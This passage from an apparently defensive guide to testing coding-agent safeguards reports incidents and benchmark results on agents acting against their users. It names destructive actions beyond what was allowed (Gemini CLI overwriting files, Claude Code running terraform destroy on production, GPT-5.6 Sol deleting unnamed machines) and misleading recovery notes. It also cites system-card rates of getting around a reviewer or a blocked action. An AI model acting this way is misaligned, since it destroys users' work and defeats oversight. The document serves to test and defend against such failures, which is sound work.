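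According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it tried to create a new one and move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded.

On Windows, if the destination in a `move` command doesn't exist, the command renames the file to that name. According to Gupta, each file in turn took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the one before, until only the last remained. The agent then tried to move the files back out of a folder that had never existed.

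The explanation is plausible only if the harness ran the commands in a way that suppressed `move`'s overwrite prompt, which WinBuzzer doesn't report. By default, `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, except in a batch script. WinBuzzer relies on Gupta's account and cites no independent examination of the computer.

Gupta blamed the missing check after the first command, and listing the new folder would indeed have exposed the failure. The commands can also be written to fail safely. On Linux, the equivalent would be:

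`mkdir ../new_folder && mv -n -- * ../new_folder/`

The shell runs `mv` only if `mkdir` succeeds. The slash at the end makes `mv` fail if the folder is missing, and `-n` stops it from overwriting existing files.

### How a clean-up destroyed a live site

Alexey Grigorev's loss of a production database in the Terraform case began with a half-finished change. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the root cause was a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev explains the steps in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

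Terraform keeps a state file that links each item in its written description to the real server or database it created. Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the Terraform project that ran his course platform. Claude had advised a separate project, but he wanted to save money by sharing some of the network. He thought the state file was in online storage, but it was on his old laptop. Without the file, Terraform treated all the existing resources as missing and planned to create about a hundred, when he expected five or six. Claude Code was running without permission checks, so it started creating them before he could react.

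Grigorev stopped it, which left a partial set of duplicates next to the live site. For the clean-up, he told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything, and it started removing the duplicates one by one.

Meanwhile, he fetched the real state file from the old laptop in a zip archive. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's state now described production. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, instead of deleting items individually. Grigorev agreed, not knowing that the file had changed. Within moments, the command deleted the live site, its database and the snapshots.

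This is Grigorev's own account, but he takes most of the blame himself, so he has little reason to invent it. The list he had asked for didn't protect him, because it described the duplicates and the later command worked from a different file. Running `terraform plan -destroy` just before the deletion would have listed the production database. An agent should repeat its checks whenever the files or settings they depend on have changed, even if it ran them a few minutes earlier.

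### The order of recovery

Suppose the agent has caused the loss from the start of the running task. It has dropped the column with the customer numbers, and `orders` now has an empty `customer_id`. The recovery should go in this order:

1. **Stop further writes.** The developer blocks the agent's login, ends its sessions and takes the shop offline. PostgreSQL initially only hides a dropped column, and the old values stay on the disk until something rewrites their rows, so a specialist may still be able to recover them. For the same reason, nobody should keep using a disk from which an agent has just deleted files. If the team has a tested rollback script that it may run even when other checks are down, this is the time to decide whether it fits the damage.
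2. **Record the state.** The developer saves the agent's session, the server's log and a copy of the damaged database. Any orders placed since the last backup exist only in that database.
3. **Establish what changed.** The server's log may show when the agent dropped the column, if the team has turned on logging of schema changes. The developer also checks whether the agent changed anything else, using the tables themselves and not just the agent's summary.
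4. **Restore to a separate place.** The developer loads the most recent good backup onto a new server. Restoring over the damaged database would erase the newer orders, and if the backup turned out to be faulty, the shop would have nothing left.
5. **Verify, then repair.** The developer checks that the restored customer numbers are complete and match real customers. After importing the old table as `orders_restored`, the developer can fill only the gaps:

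```sql
UPDATE orders SET customer_id = r.cust_ref
FROM orders_restored AS r
WHERE orders.id = r.id AND orders.customer_id IS NULL;
```

6. **Resume.** The shop reopens once a query finds no order without a customer. Only then does the developer restart the agent's task, from the actual state of the database and not from the agent's old plan.

The `UPDATE` is safe to repeat because it doesn't change existing customer numbers. It can't restore the numbers for orders placed after the backup but before the loss, so the developer has to rebuild those from another source, such as the payment provider's records.

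The agent can help with these steps, but it shouldn't declare the recovery complete. In 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that a Gemini agent took a live portal offline for 33 minutes, then wrote recovery notes that made it look as if it had fixed the problem. The AI Incident Database lists news reports of the claim. Whether or not the claim is accurate, developers can avoid depending on such notes by running the final query themselves.

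### Testing a restore

A success message from a backup job shows only that the job ran. The file may be empty or incomplete, it may lack a table added last month, or nobody may have the key to decrypt it. Amazon's event log showed that a backup had finished at two o'clock that morning, but the backup was gone when Grigorev clicked on it. Amazon could restore his data only because it still had a hidden copy.

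Even a restore can fail without an obvious sign. When `psql` loads an export saved as plain SQL, it continues past errors and exits with code 0, as it does with migrations. PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` also leaves out logins, so a new server may have all the orders but no account the shop can use to read them.

The shop should therefore restore its latest export to an empty server on a schedule and check that:

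- `orders` has about as many rows as production
- the newest order is less than a day old
- every order has a customer number that exists
- `monthly.sql` gives the same figures as production for a month that has already closed
- the shop's application can log in and show an order.

The developer should also time the restore, since the shop would be closed for roughly that long. With daily exports, the shop could also lose up to a day of orders.

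The shop has to keep its backups for longer than the interval between restore tests. If it keeps them for 14 days but tests a restore once a month, a fault in the backup job could go unnoticed until every good copy had expired. With weekly tests, the shop would find the fault while it still had some good copies.

Grigorev now restores backups routinely, which also tests whether they work. A nightly job exports the latest backup to files that neither the database nor Terraform controls. The same script can turn those files back into a working database, which he uses for experiments on his own computer.

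## Testing the setup before relying on it

The setup for the rename now includes a container, read-only mounts, separate logins, a checking script, a classifier, a deployment pipeline and a backup. A mistake in any of them may stay hidden until the agent does something harmful. The developer should therefore run an acceptance test, a fixed series of checks, before giving the agent real work:

| Step | What the developer does | What a pass looks like |
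|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden operations | Attempts each one from inside the container | The expected restriction refuses it and nothing changes |
| 2. Permitted operations | Repeats a finished task of the same kind by hand | Every step works with the agent's own access |
| 3. Broken safeguards | Breaks each safeguard on purpose | The harness responds in the way the developer chose for that fault |
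| 4. Injected faults | Gives the agent a task with a hidden fault | The agent retries, finishes or hands over, as the fault requires |
| 5. Restore | Loads the latest export and repairs a damaged copy | The data is complete and the shop's application works |

The order matters because later results depend on earlier ones. An agent that leaves an old migration script alone in step 4 may not have tried to edit it, so only step 1 can show that the read-only mount works. The developer should repeat the whole test after changing the model, the harness or the settings.

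### Checking that forbidden operations fail

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Boundary-Bench, a benchmark that runs coding agents under security restrictions. Before each run, it checks the restrictions with three kinds of probe. Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation. Adversarial probes try less obvious routes to the same operation, such as a nested shell, a child process or a numeric network address in place of a name. Enablement probes check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the benchmark discards the sandbox and starts a new one, so a faulty sandbox never counts against the agent.

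For the rename, the developer can run similar probes in the container under the agent's account:

```bash
touch .git/config
python3 -c "open('migrations/0041_refunds.sql', 'a')"
pg_isready -h db.shop.example
psql "$TEST_DATABASE_URL" -c "BEGIN; ALTER TABLE refunds RENAME COLUMN cust_ref TO probe; ROLLBACK;"
```

The first two commands should end with "Read-only file system", the third (which looks for the production server) with "no response", and the fourth with "must be owner of table refunds". None would do damage if a restriction were missing, because `touch` changes only a file's timestamp, the Python command writes nothing, `pg_isready` doesn't log in, and `ROLLBACK` undoes the rename.

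A command can also fail because the developer mistyped a name. The developer should repeat each probe outside the container, with access that ought to allow it. If it fails there too, the probe is faulty.

Commands that a developer types into a shell don't pass through the harness, so the harness's rules need a separate test. The developer can ask the agent to run `sudo true`, then check the session log for both the tool call and the harness's refusal. If the model didn't make the call, the deny rule is still untested.

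### Checking permitted operations and broken safeguards

For the second step, the developer can repeat a column rename from the project's history in the container by editing the code, adding a migration script, running it on the test database and running the tests. If a step needs access the agent doesn't have, the developer should change the policy or the task before the agent starts.

The third step checks whether each safeguard fails closed or open as planned. The developer starts the container without the `.git` mount, and the start-up script should refuse to launch the agent. Removing a comma from the rules file should prevent a session from starting. A `psql` command with "don't" in a comment should crash `check_sql.py`, and the wrapper should then block the command and report that the check broke. A crash in the formatting script should produce only a warning and let the session continue.

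A classifier outage is harder to stage when the classifier and the agent's model use the same service, because blocking that service stops both. If the developer can't stage the outage, the test record should list it as untested.

### Injecting faults and restoring data

ImpasseBench's blockers are a good source of faults for the fourth step. The developer should write down the correct response before each run, because afterwards it is easy to accept a response that is only plausible.

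To test the agent on the rename, the developer can restart the test database, make `postgres` the owner of `orders`, hide the tests, rename the column beforehand, or cut the connection just after the server commits the rename. The agent passes if it waits for the restart to finish, checks the columns before retrying after the lost connection, and reports the other faults without working around them.

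The developer should test the restore last. Besides checking the restored data, they should delete some customer numbers from a copy and have a colleague repair them using the written recovery steps. The colleague should be someone who didn't write the steps, because the author may fill a gap from memory. The developer should also run the pipeline's rollback script on a copy of production.

### What restrictions cost in Boundary-Bench

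Restrictions can also make an agent slower, more expensive and less likely to finish. To measure this, Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 model-harness pairs on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each pair attempted each task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

At the open level, agents had administrator rights and unrestricted use of files and the network. At the middle level, they ran as ordinary users. At the strictest level, they also ran as ordinary users, but could reach only their own model provider and a fixed list of 205 domains, and could write only to their workspace, temporary folders and caches. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions.

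Every pair completed fewer tasks at the strictest level than at the open one, and every pair cost more:

| Model and harness | Success, open → strictest | Loss in points | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | 7.1 | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | 9.7 | 29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% → 67.8% | 11.2 | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% → 63.3% | 11.6 | 33.0% |
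| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% → 65.2% | 12.3 | 34.8% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% → 44.2% | 15.4 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% → 63.3% | 15.7 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% → 40.4% | 16.5 | 34.4% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% → 54.7% | 17.6 | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% → 55.8% | 17.6 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | 18.0 | 16.0% |
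| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | 18.3 | 21.4% |

Part of each loss was unavoidable, because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. For the other 82, the researchers showed that a permitted solution existed. On those tasks, the runs ended like this:

| Policy level | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Finished with a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
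| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. Successful runs also took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens. Developers should therefore base time limits and budgets on runs under the real restrictions, not on unrestricted tests.

About three-quarters of the drop in success (5.6 of 7.4 points) already appeared at the middle level, where agents lost only their administrator rights. Many of the benchmark's own solutions install system packages, which requires those rights. If an agent already runs as an ordinary user, adding network and file limits may reduce its success much less.

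Replaying a known solution was a good predictor of where agents would struggle. Under the strictest policy, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, compared with a fall from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 where the researchers had to write a new one. This supports repeating an old rename by hand in step 2.

In 100 restricted runs on each of two tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's median cost was about three times that of its unrestricted runs, mostly because it worked around the restrictions by rebuilding tools from source or finding substitute data. It completed one task as often as it did without restrictions, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

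Agents also kept trying to reach blocked websites. Runs that hit a network block had 10.5 network denials on average, some of which were automatic retries by package installers. However, agents didn't repeat an operation after a read-only or "not permitted" error. Telling the agent which sites are off limits might prevent some of the blocked requests, but the study didn't test that.

Boundary-Bench measures how much restrictions hinder agents but not how much harm those restrictions prevent, so it can't show whether a policy is worthwhile. It covers only one set of tasks, and three runs per task are too few to rank pairs with similar results. The results also apply to each pair as a whole, not to the model alone. When the researchers moved Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success at the open level fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. All the researchers work for Accomplish AI, which works on agents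 and paid for the tests, but they have published the code so that others can repeat the tests.

### Telling an agent's error from a faulty test

Six of the seven impossible tasks required the agent to write somewhere the policy had made read-only, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets and wasn't on the approved list. In the shop, a request to correct an old migration script would also be impossible if the container mounts that script read-only.

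Davidovich and colleagues also found five faulty graders, the scripts that decide whether a run passed. Each checked for a detail that the task didn't require. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite, but the grader checked for it only where an administrator would install it. Under the strictest policy, no run passed. After the researchers made the grader check the agents' workspace too, 80.6% passed. The pass rate on a second task rose from 0% to 19.4%, and the rates on the other three didn't change.

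Another grader was too lenient because it accepted a correct token count for a dataset without checking that the agent had counted the tokens. Agents passed 13 restricted runs this way even though they couldn't download the dataset, perhaps because their models had memorised the answer.

If the grader for the rename requires a script named `0042_rename_cust_ref.sql`, it will reject a correct script with another name. If it checks only that `customer_id` exists, it will pass an agent that deleted the customer numbers and added an empty column. Before testing the agent, the developer should run the grader on a correct result and on a deliberately wrong one.

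When a run fails, these records help to find out why:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Full session log, with tool calls, output and exit codes | What the agent attempted and what it learned |
| Denials from the sandbox and network proxy | Whether a restriction stopped the action |
| PostgreSQL's log, with logins and statements | What reached the database |
| File and column lists from before and after the run | What changed |
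| The grader's own output | Which check failed |
| Model, harness version and settings | Whether the run used the intended setup |

Suppose the grader reports that the column still has its old name. If PostgreSQL's log records a successful rename in `shop_test`, the grader may be connected to another database. If that log contains no rename and the session log shows the agent never ran its migration, the agent made the error.

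The logs must be complete. In Boundary-Bench, about 36% of the transcripts were too long to store in full. A shortened transcript can show that a restriction blocked the agent, but it can't rule out a block in the missing part. The logs should also record which model answered each request and whether a safety filter ended the run. Safety filters at OpenAI and Anthropic ended 73 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic passes flagged requests to it.

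### How many runs a claim needs

For a fixed restriction, one attempt by each route is usually enough. A model can act differently each time, so a few clean runs prove little. If an agent does nothing unsafe in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of unsafe runs is:

`1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

| Runs without an unsafe action | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
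| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Chen and colleagues' study, agents with the basic tools made an unsafe request after they had enough evidence to stop in 3.89% of blocked runs. If an agent's true rate were 3.89%, a developer who tested it on 50 such runs would have about a 14% chance (`0.9611^50`) of seeing no unsafe request and missing the problem.

Comparing two setups takes more runs. The escalation tool cut that rate from 3.89% to 0.68%. A team would need about 340 runs of each setup to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level.

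The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. A hundred runs with the same fault give a bound for that fault only. The developer can't keep repeating a batch until one comes out clean, or drop failed runs from the count. After a change to the prompt, the count starts again.

Cost limits how much a small team can learn from testing. At the average Boundary-Bench cost under the strictest policy, 300 runs would cost about $200 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $980 with Claude Opus 5. For the rename, 20 runs spread over the planned faults should reveal the most common mistakes, but they can't show that the agent is safe enough to be given the production login.

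### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Developers of models publish some results of their own in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe several tests of destructive or unauthorised actions:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's workspace contains changes made by the user | Overwriting those changes | GPT-5.6 Sol 17%, GPT-5.6 Luna 27% |
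| Auto-review, the second model that reviews commands in Codex, has refused an action | Retrying something similar or getting around the reviewer | Sol 5%, Astra 0% |
| The environment has returned a warning, such as an access-denied error | Looking for another way to do the same thing | Sol 64%, Astra 19% |
| A workplace task has unclear instructions and complex permissions | Taking a destructive action | Sol 2.9%, Astra 0% |
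| A model continues recorded coding sessions from inside OpenAI | Doing something a user would strongly object to | About 53% fewer flags for Astra than for Sol |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate ranges from 2.9% to 64% across tests, partly because the tests begin at different points and define failure differently. The Auto-review test starts just after a refusal, so its 5% is a share of refusals, and most ordinary sessions may never include one. In one test, looking for another route after a warning is a failure, but the workplace figure includes only actual destruction.

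Settings also change the results. In the workplace test, a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation reduced Sol's rate of destructive actions to 0%. In another test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard security tasks. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, though OpenAI's launch announcement reports 48% for what appears to be the same test. Astra's rate is 0% in both sources.

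OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. In the simulated coding sessions, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI's description of the Auto-review test also omits the number of runs, so a reader can't use the zero failures observed to calculate an upper bound on Astra's failure rate.

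OpenAI also found failures outside its tests, while monitoring how its own staff used Sol. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others, stopped their running processes and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might be gone. The developer can easily copy the workspace test for the rename by adding a line to `orders.py` while the agent is working and checking afterwards that it is still there. The developer should also check that the rename is complete, because Sol both completed the task and kept the user's changes in only 44% of cases.

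Anthropic's results are harder to compare with these. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or go beyond its limits, which compares models without giving a failure rate. Anthropic widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Like OpenAI, it ran tests without some of the protections that customers get. The Claude Code tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 omitted the additional production safeguards. In June, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

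Newer models may behave differently again. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi lists a test from the models' system card that checks whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, from which other developers download code. Developers can use such tests as ideas for step 4, but should measure failure rates with the model, harness and restrictions they will use in practice.
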